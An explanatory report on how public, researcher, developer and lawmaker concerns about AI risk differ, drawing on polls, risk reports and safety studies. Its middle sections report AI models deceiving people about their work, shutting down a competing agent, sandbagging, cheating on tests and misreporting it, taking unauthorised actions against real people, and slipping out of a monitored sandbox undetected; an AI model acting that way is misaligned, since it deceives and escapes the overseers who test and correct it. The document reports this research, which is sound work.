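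Both questions are fair, and each could support an honest headline: "More than a quarter of voters expect AI to wipe us out" or "Only one voter in seventeen sees AI as a top issue". A senator who read only the first would expect many letters about AI, but the second was a better guide to what her voters were thinking about in June 2026.

A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, while only about 2% both thought extinction likely and ranked AI that high. So roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with roughly 5% of everyone else, and rounding could account for most of that difference. If fear of AI made people rank it higher, the voters with the most extreme fear should have differed more from everyone else.

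Perhaps some of them had not thought about extinction before being asked, and chose "likely" without meaning much by it. Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. On this view, an event could turn the worry of the 27% into political pressure. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would do so.

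Distrust of government is another possible explanation. In Pew's February survey, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. People who expect the government to regulate AI badly have less reason to want it to make AI a priority. But this wouldn't explain Gallup's result, because Gallup asks only what the problem is, not who should fix it.

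### What changes with the wording

Americans' answers about the AI race with China also depend on whether they have to choose between safety and staying ahead. In the CBS survey, most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended two days later, respondents had to choose between safe, responsible development and staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 73% chose safety, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Most people probably want both, and politicians can cite whichever poll supports the bill they already favor.

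Headlines can also change how poll results come across. In mid-September, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for the news site Politico how likely AI was to destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reported the result under the headline *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gave the breakdown: 17% thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. There is a majority only if the moderate group is included, though the 37% who remain without it are still a remarkable number. The title of Salvanto's video report on a separate CBS poll, *Most Americans think AI will harm humans, CBS News polling shows*, went further by turning a worry about what AI might do into a belief about what it will do.

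How far Republicans and Democrats disagree also depends on the question. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but similar shares of both wanted the government to prioritise human control. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Yet 17% of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters told Public First that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Republicans may hear a question about the speed or seriousness of AI as a question about President Trump, who has opposed slowing it down. A bill about human control might therefore win support from both parties more easily than one about slowing development.

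Respondents also differ in what they take "AI" to mean. In 2025 the polling company Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split over whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, with 42% on one side and 41% on the other. That year, Pew found five times as many people concerned as excited. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* put the Ipsos question to 500 American adults in October 2025, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Most had ChatGPT or something similar in mind. Only 36% had considered any effect on society, such as job losses or the spread of surveillance.

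Among people who had thought only about their own lives, 62% said the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. Among those who had considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Second Raven concludes that the frame a person uses determines the answer. The interviews can't establish that, because people gave their reasons only after answering, and someone who already dislikes AI may cite society's problems to justify that dislike. But the interviews suggest why Pew's question about AI's growing use in daily life would produce more negative answers than a question about products.

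More detail in a question can also change the answer. People leaned against AI in warfare when Slingshot asked about it generally, but more supported it than opposed it when the question described AI processing targeting data in Iran. They also distinguished between a machine that analyses and one that decides. Questions about "AI" and "human survival" are very general, so opinions on a particular rule for frontier models could be quite different.

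### What support survives a named cost

Support for regulation looks very broad when a question mentions no drawbacks. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adult citizens from 17 February to 20 March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Fear doesn't fully explain this demand for rules, since 43% of the small group who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive said the same.

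People can support safety rules for AI even when the rules have some drawbacks. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% said companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But people who already think AI is moving too fast may not see slower development as much of a drawback. It also seems to mainly affect the companies, and 74% of the same respondents had little or no trust in those companies' leaders.

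Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 people online from 29 January to 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*. Respondents first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI. The pollsters then attached drawbacks to those principles, such as legal liability for companies or expense for taxpayers, and finally made people choose between competing positions. Support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it meant that the United States would give up some control. Child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards stayed popular after the pollsters named their drawbacks.

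This difference matters for the risks that developers describe. Requiring a company to test its chatbot on teenagers' questions places no burden on the country. Independent tests of a frontier model add little burden, and they fall under the verifiable standards that Fathom's respondents continued to support. But if several countries are racing to build the same systems, preventing loss of control may require an agreement that binds all of them, and respondents were less willing to support that kind of measure.

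Fathom's sample may have been friendlier to AI than the general public. Nearly two-thirds of its respondents used AI at least weekly, and more said they were excited about it (40%) than concerned (23%), almost the reverse of Pew's results. Question wording may also explain some of the gap between the two surveys. These differences do less to undermine the drop from 47% to 34%, since both figures come from the same survey.

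### Whether the pattern is American

Americans seem to worry about AI more than most people do. Faverio and Kikuchi note that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked about it. The preference for safety over innovation is much more widely shared. Lundgren and Tallberg ran an experiment in seven countries in which respondents chose between complete proposals, so every answer involved a trade-off. Respondents preferred safety by the widest margins in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, by smaller margins in Brazil and South Africa, and by a modest margin in India. Only Chinese respondents showed no clear preference.

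Countries differed more over who should make the rules. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government to companies. Brazilians leaned slightly towards letting technology firms regulate themselves, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People in five of the seven countries wanted international cooperation on rules, but in the two countries that lead in AI, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans were undecided. The American result fits Fathom's. Lundgren and Tallberg used a different method and sample, so the agreement suggests that the reluctance to give up control is real.

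Across the seven countries, preferences also depended on how AI would be used. People wanted government rather than companies in charge of AI in policing and war, but showed no clear preference between the two for AI at work. They favoured international rules most strongly for war. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people see firms as the natural authority in the workplace and military AI as a problem that crosses borders. None of the proposals dealt with an agent that copies itself to a server in another country, which would also cross borders.

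The public in many other countries also appears to give AI low priority. For *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), Gallup asked people in 107 countries and areas to name their country's biggest problem. The leading answers worldwide were the economy, work, governance and safety. Gallup spoke to about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each place between March and October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Americans differed from most of the world mainly in naming politics first, as people did in only eight other countries.

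## What developers and AI researchers worry about

The companies that train frontier models describe their worries in three main kinds of document. In a safety framework, a company promises stronger protections once a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, called thresholds. In a system card, published with a new model, it reports the model's test results. In a risk report, it estimates how much harm its models could do, including models it uses internally but has not released.

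### Thresholds and risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes changes to two of the company's thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and one for AI that helps people develop new biological or chemical weapons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The concern with weapons and cyberattacks is mostly that people will misuse AI. Automated research worries developers because models might improve faster than people can learn to understand or control them.

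Anthropic devotes more than 60 pages of its report to loss of control, which few people mention to pollsters unprompted. The report covers it under misalignment, meaning that a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended. No single ability can be measured to assess this risk, so Anthropic builds a case from eight claims. For example, it argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting in secret, and that the misbehaviour it already knows about would probably do little harm. It also thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected faults that affect all its behaviour. If a model did have such faults, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

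Anthropic has four reasons to think such hidden faults are very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the specific training its current models received, and its tests of those models. It judges that each reason alone makes hidden faults only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can together make a strong case, but not if they share a flaw. If several generations of models had been hiding faults from testers, the good record of earlier models would be misleading for the same reason as the latest test results.

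Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. The Japanese news article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, from ITmedia, attributes the change to what models did in tests. Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's latest frontier model, sometimes misled people about the quality of its work. When it had to compete with other agents for resources, it shut one of them down. Testers designed these extreme situations to bring out bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often the model would act this way in ordinary use.

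METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, guessed that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, the risk may not stay low, because each generation of models is more capable than the last. The review was limited because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

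A more capable model can behave better without being safer. *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, describes Anthropic's view that a model it announced in April could be both its best-behaved so far and the one with the most dangerous failures. People give a more capable model more important work and watch it less closely, so its rare mistakes matter more.

The same documents also cover some familiar harms. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi's commentary on a system card from June, lists biology, hacking and the development of frontier models as the subjects that trigger the new model's safeguards. System cards also routinely report how models respond to talk of suicide and to requests for sexual material about children. Copying and job losses fit the format less well, because a system card describes what a model does. An illustrator's complaint about copying concerns what the company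 did before the model existed, and job losses depend on what employers decide.

### Why it matters that a model suspects a test

If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, every safety result becomes less reliable, whatever risk the test was about. Anthropic acknowledges, among the limitations in its report, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari describes the company's worry that a model might "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than it can. A model with bad aims could do this to improve its chances of being released or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

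Models do suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its pre-release tests of frontier models. In 96% of runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). But a model can suspect a test and still behave as usual, without misleading anyone.

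When a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, the model may look worse instead of better. In November, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real cases from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models voiced suspicion in 57% to 84% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 5% to 24% of real cases. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

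The models' behavior seems to have depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. When they guessed correctly, they respected the warnings 61% of the time. When they thought testers were checking whether they would resist malicious instructions planted by an attacker, they did so only 23% of the time, perhaps because they mistook the warnings for the attack. Hsu and Arnesen tested only six models and could match tests to real cases only roughly. Still, the result suggests that developers can't correct for models' suspicion that they are being tested by simply assuming that models behave worse in real use than in tests.

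A dispute between AISI and Anthropic shows how hard it can be to interpret a good test result. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test. Newer models behaved better when the two organisations investigated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the organisations disagreed about whether better training had made the newer models safer or the models had noticed that they were being tested. If the models had noticed, the investigators may have learned little about how those models behave elsewhere.

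A model's belief that it is in a test doesn't fully excuse bad behaviour either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence that something is wrong, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

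Asking models what they did may not make up for unreliable tests, because models don't always admit to cheating. AISI studied cheating, which it defined as breaking a task's rules or going beyond what the task allowed, by running five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, though AISI warns that its monitor may have missed some cases. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone. A test could still overstate a model's capabilities if the model cheats, or understate them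 if it sandbags.

The other option is to watch models while they work, often by having a second AI system read their actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. For example, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among models AISI had tested was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is less useful if the model can do more of its thinking without writing it down.

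AISI also told models to try to leave a simulated, weakly protected test environment while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it got out unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its protections turned off. It still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour takes a lot of reasoning or is hard to hide.

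### What AI researchers say

Most people who study AI don't work for the companies that write these documents. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and believe their survey is the largest of its kind. They emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers on a popular research website. The response rate was 7.6%, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

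The survey included an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues sorted each of the 3,718 answers into up to three categories. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe that humanity could not recover from, and 4% named alignment and control. One researcher wrote that they worried about people using much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, not about a rogue AI system.

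O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a corrective to the attention existential risk gets from the media and policymakers. But it probably understates how many researchers had developers' concerns in mind. Alignment and control is a closely related category, and the two together could account for up to 7.4% of answers, about the same as jobs. The question also asked for only one worry, so, as with Gallup's question about the most important problem, a researcher could be very worried about loss of control and still name something else.

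About half of the researchers surveyed thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. The survey didn't define the term, but it usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Of the researchers who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of the other researchers, who worried more about hype. This suggests that much of the researchers' disagreement is about what AI will become.

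Many researchers seem closer to artists than to developers in their views on copying. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. 47% of university researchers wanted companies to get the creator's explicit permission first, as did 43% of those in industry. In a separate poll of the British public, 37% wanted this, though a quarter answered "don't know".

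Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares 2024 surveys of 1,013 experts and 5,410 American adults. Among specific worries, the largest difference was over jobs, with 56% of the public but only 25% of experts extremely or very concerned that AI would eliminate them. The public was also more likely to be highly concerned about losing human connection (57%, compared with 37% of experts). Similar shares of the public (66%) and experts (70%) were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about bias.

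Experts were much more hopeful than the public. 15% of experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Experts may well be right that they will benefit, since people who build AI have better prospects than people whose work it might replace. But both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Pew's list of specific harms did not include loss of control.

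In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person read a random 15 of 71 short statements about the next ten years and rated how likely, risky and useful each development was, and whether it would be good or bad. On average, experts thought the developments more likely than the public did. But the public rated "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" and "AI will destroy humanity" as more likely than the experts did.

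This result is less solid than it sounds. Each person saw only 15 statements, so about 25 experts would have rated each one. The public's ratings also varied much less between statements than the experts' did. If most people gave every prediction a middling score, their ratings would be higher than the experts' for anything the experts thought far-fetched, even if they didn't particularly fear it. The data are also old. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, notes that Brauner and colleagues collected them in early 2023, just after ChatGPT had set off a wave of news coverage.

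### Three different gaps

These surveys and documents suggest three gaps rather than a single one between the public and "experts". The public and developers differ mainly over priorities. Most Americans worry about AI acting on its own to harm people when a pollster asks about it, but they don't raise it themselves. Anthropic gives this risk the longest part of a report on the worst things its models might do.

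The public and researchers differ mainly over how much good AI will do and whether it will take people's jobs, but they largely agree about misinformation, bias and the need for more regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues also compared their results with a 2023 survey of the British public. Researchers and the public chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

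Researchers and developers differ mainly on loss of control. The German public was closer to developers on this than German academics were, which counts somewhat against the idea that people would share developers' worries if they understood AI better. However, the researchers answered in 2023 and 2024, and the developers' documents are from 2026, after agents had become much more capable. Researchers may have changed their minds since then. A risk report is also meant to cover the worst that could happen, so it will look more alarming than a list of what individuals worry about most.

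Working for a company does not seem to explain the gap by itself. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers at firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI. They named jobs and hype more often than university researchers did, but the paper reports no such difference for loss of control. Probably few of these firms were training frontier models, so the result is weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI.

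### Are developers warning out of self-interest?

Some critics think that developers talk about distant dangers because it is good for business. A company that warns its product might escape human control is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Talk of future catastrophe can also draw attention away from complaints about copying, and large companies can afford to comply with complicated safety rules more easily than small ones. O'Donovan and colleagues argue for scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake in assessing a technology. In Pew's survey, 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies.

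Safety and commercial interest sometimes favor the same decision. One of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 limits its use for developing frontier models. This could slow the spread of dangerous systems, and it also makes it harder for Anthropic's rivals to use the company's best public model to catch up.

Staff at these companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, twelve days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by what proved to be OpenAI's agents. They warn that AI might improve faster than people can understand or control it, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They don't call for a slowdown now. A copy of the first list of names has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By September the total had reached 1,386, according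 to the Ukrainian news site Babel.

Some employees who signed the open letter described the same problem with tests that their companies' documents describe. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a Google DeepMind employee who signed as Xerxes: "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." Others, such as Dean Ball of OpenAI, said they did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but wanted a plan in case it was.

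The signatures are weaker evidence of sincerity than their number suggests. Anthropic's chief executive signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, so most signatories were agreeing with their employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording. By the first evening, about 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI division had signed, according to a count, quoted by thezvi, that takes employee numbers from LinkedIn. The others may have disagreed or not yet seen the statement.

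The statement does help explain why people would keep building something they fear. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors and might not make the world any safer. If all of them had to slow down together, none would lose its place, so a worried employee has a coherent reason to stay and ask for government help. Such a rule would also suit companies that are already ahead, so the request fits both sincere fear and self-interest.

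Resignations are more convincing because people who resign usually give something up. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly on 9 September and said that colleagues there and at OpenAI sincerely believed AI could destroy humanity by the end of the decade. According to Babel, two more former safety researchers, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then said they had left because they feared AI could get out of control. Three people can't represent thousands of researchers, and those who resign are likely to be the most worried. But their leaving doesn't seem to serve their employers' interests.

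Companies have not always wanted such warnings made public, either. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports. Companies would have had little reason to restrict warnings about AI if the warnings were mainly advertising.

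Developers are no longer the only source of evidence for these risks. AISI, which is part of the British government and has no model to sell, found both the cheating and the decline in monitoring. Anthropic also gains little commercially from admitting that its own safety tests may be unreliable. The critics' better argument is that a company can sincerely fear losing control of its models and still prefer that officials spend their time on that problem instead of on who should pay the writers whose books it used.

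## How public concern reaches lawmakers

Lawmakers learn what people worry about from the news, from advocates' and constituents' stories, and from formal consultations. They also have their own beliefs and know that rich donors may spend money for or against them. Each of these influences favours some risks over others, so the worries that reach a legislature can differ a good deal from those in the polls.

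Some public interest in AI seems to reach Congress. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with the 1,477 that members of Congress posted. After accounting for how much Congress had already been tweeting about AI, he found that a rise in the public's tweets helped predict a later rise in Congress's, but only for tweets about AI in general and its role in the economy. A rise in public tweets about ethical and social problems, such as bias or threats to human rights, did not help predict a later rise in Congress's tweets about them.

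Ethical problems came up in 28% of Congress's tweets about AI, compared with 5% of the public's, so members' interest in them probably came from elsewhere, perhaps from experts and campaigners. The study also can't prove that the public influenced Congress on the economy, because the same event could prompt the public to tweet first and members of Congress to tweet later. It predates ChatGPT, and Schiff did not track loss of control as a separate subject.

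### What news coverage emphasises

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on 31,252 English-language articles about AI from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used a language model to pick out the 12,385 articles that reported some harm and sort the harms into seven categories. The model's categories mostly matched the researchers' own on a sample of 300 harms they had sorted by hand.

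In the American articles, social, economic and environmental harms came up most often (37%), followed by misuse (31%). Safety failures and limitations came up in 20%. That category includes loss of control, which developers worry about, but also systems that are unreliable or hard to interpret, so loss of control must account for only part of the 20%.

Left-wing and right-wing American outlets reported different harms, and sometimes made opposite complaints about the same kind of harm. Misuse appeared in 43% of articles from right-wing outlets, some of which accused the government of using AI to push left-wing views, while left-wing outlets worried about AI spreading far-right material. A Republican and a Democrat could therefore both hear a lot about misuse and want incompatible laws. When covering safety failures, left-wing outlets tended to write about chatbots with weak safeguards, and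 right-wing outlets about extinction or losing control of civilisation.

Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they found, mainly because the others had disappeared or required a subscription. The sample may therefore under-represent newspapers that many politicians read. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American dailies, found that they also emphasised everyday uses and current effects of AI over speculation about its future. Their coverage was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

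These priorities can shift. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reported incidents into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and synthetic media. Some themes' share of coverage grew, some shrank, and others came and went. But even when journalists report more incidents, the public may not notice them more, because coverage of other AI topics, such as new products, may grow faster. According to the organisation's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, incidents have been getting more attention but make up a falling share of all AI news.

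### Stories and expert briefings

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested whether a story about one person moves American state legislators more than a page of facts does, as advocates often assume. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021 and invite them to a webinar. Some offices received a story, some received expert information with a fact sheet, and a comparison group received only background on the think tank. Each type of email came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. The researchers then recorded who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

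*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that engagement was 34% higher among legislative offices that were emailed a story than in the comparison group, and 28% higher among those emailed expert information. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories work better. Emails about ethical issues did as well as those about competition. One of the ethical stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him.

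These percentages are relative to the comparison group. If 10 in every 100 of those offices had engaged, a 34% increase would mean 13 or 14 in every 100. The experiment measured whether an email got a legislator's attention, for example through a click on a link, but not whether the legislator later did anything about the issue, such as sponsoring a bill.

Still, the result matters for loss of control, which had no clear real-world case to build a story around until July 2026. The experiment suggests that expert information can get legislators' attention too, although none of the emails were about AI escaping human control. An email is also a weak substitute for testimony. A mother who tells a committee how a chatbot talked to her son before he died could affect legislators far more than an emailed link would, and perhaps more than a researcher with a chart could.

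Offices were more likely to engage in states that had not yet passed any AI laws, and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. The second result makes it harder to inform legislators cheaply, because part-time legislatures with few staff probably need the information most but were less likely to engage.

### Formal consultations

When a government invites comments on a proposed policy, anyone can reply, but very few people do. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines three consultations on AI. The United States received 326 comments, Australia 510 and Colombia 73.

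The American consultation in early 2024 covered models whose weights anyone can download. Such models matter for loss of control because a developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copies. Officials asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most commenters answered only a few. Individuals sent 74% of the comments, but Aaronson and Moreno describe the participants as insiders with a stake in the issue. The anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models. People with only the general unease about AI that polls record probably have no opinion on model weights and no reason to comment.

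In Colombia, the ministry published a draft plan two days before the consultation opened and gave people just over a week to respond. More than half of the respondents were academics. The ministry released the final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. It told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments and used the relevant ones, but the plan doesn't identify any resulting changes.

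Australia made more effort, allowing two months for comments and holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and several round tables. People may also have been keener to take part because the consultation coincided with the official report on Robodebt, a scandal in which the government unlawfully pursued welfare recipients using an automated system. The government later published a response linking what it had heard to particular measures, including a temporary expert group to design safeguards.

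Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This may be too harsh on Australia, since the expert group answered requests for specialised oversight. It is also hard to tell from published documents whether comments changed anything, because a government that already agreed with most of them would have had little to change, and one that quietly dropped a bad idea might never mention it. The more basic problem is that a few hundred comments from people who already follow AI policy are very weak evidence of what the public wants, even if officials read every one.

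### What officials already believe

Public concern can also reach officials without anyone passing it on, because officials see the same news and use the same chatbots as everyone else. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials from American counties, cities and townships, with about 500 taking part in each of 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans, it rose from 43% to 68%. The surveys can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events that year, but support grew while the public was paying much more attention to AI.

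Most officials expected AI to bring more surveillance (83%), more misinformation (69%), weaker data security (64%) and more political polarisation (59%) by 2050. Nearly half (48%) expected it to reduce the number of jobs in their area. Republicans and Democrats largely agreed about these effects but disagreed more about policy. But 52% of the officials did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

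Officials who feel poorly informed may rely heavily on whoever is available to advise them. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 American states had set up committees to study AI and recommend policies. They analysed the 18 that had published reports, nearly all between 2023 and 2025. For each area of life, such as health or education, they gave a report two points if it discussed the benefits of AI in depth, one if it only touched on them, and none if it left them out. They scored risks the same way.

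The committees discussed benefits in more depth than risks. For health, the reports earned 23 of a possible 36 points on benefits and 17 on risks. For government services, they earned 30 on benefits and 21 on risks. No report mentioned any risk in agriculture. This emphasis on benefits fits the committees' purposes. Eleven of the 18 wanted to help their state's economy benefit from AI, although 15 gave responsible governance as a goal.

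Migineishvili and colleagues also compared the risks in these committee reports with those in the research literature, using a database that sorts risks into the same seven categories as the news study. AI pursuing its own goals against people's wishes, the risk on the list closest to loss of control, appeared in 48% of the research documents and in none of the committee reports. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57% of the research documents but only about one in six committee reports. The committee reports mentioned more familiar risks about as often as the research did. For example, 61% of the reports and 63% of the research documents mentioned unfair discrimination, while 44% of the reports and 41% of the research documents mentioned growing inequality or worse jobs.

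This comparison somewhat exaggerates the committees' neglect, because the database was built from documents written to catalogue AI risks, whereas a state committee might have been asked mainly how to use AI in its own offices. But that can't fully explain the zero, because the researchers counted even brief mentions of a risk. 11 of the reports did mention some kind of safety failure or limitation, but these were mostly about systems whose decisions nobody can explain. The broad safety category in the news study could hide a similar imbalance.

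The committees' choice of witnesses may partly explain what they left out. Of the 35 outsiders who contributed to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft and Google. Although Google trains frontier models, industry witnesses evidently did not raise developers' warnings. A company that sends someone to talk to state lawmakers about better public services has little reason to bring up loss of control over AI, even if its researchers discuss that risk in their safety reports.

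### Campaign money

Two groups with opposite aims for AI policy spent heavily on the 2026 American elections. Both run super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. Public First opposes preemption and wants developers to disclose more about their frontier models.

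Both groups have backers in the AI industry, so neither simply represents public concern. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to HR NEWS (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Intercept. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's side. Anthropic gave a reported $20 million to a related nonprofit, on condition that the money not go towards elections.

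NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. The difference in success rates is weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. Days before the election, The Intercept reported that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

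The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier models, lost by about four points after Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $13 million to $15 million supporting him. It isn't clear that Leading the Future's spending decided the result. The governor and the retiring congressman supported the winner, Micah Lasher, and a group backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores because they let him run as an opponent of the AI industry.

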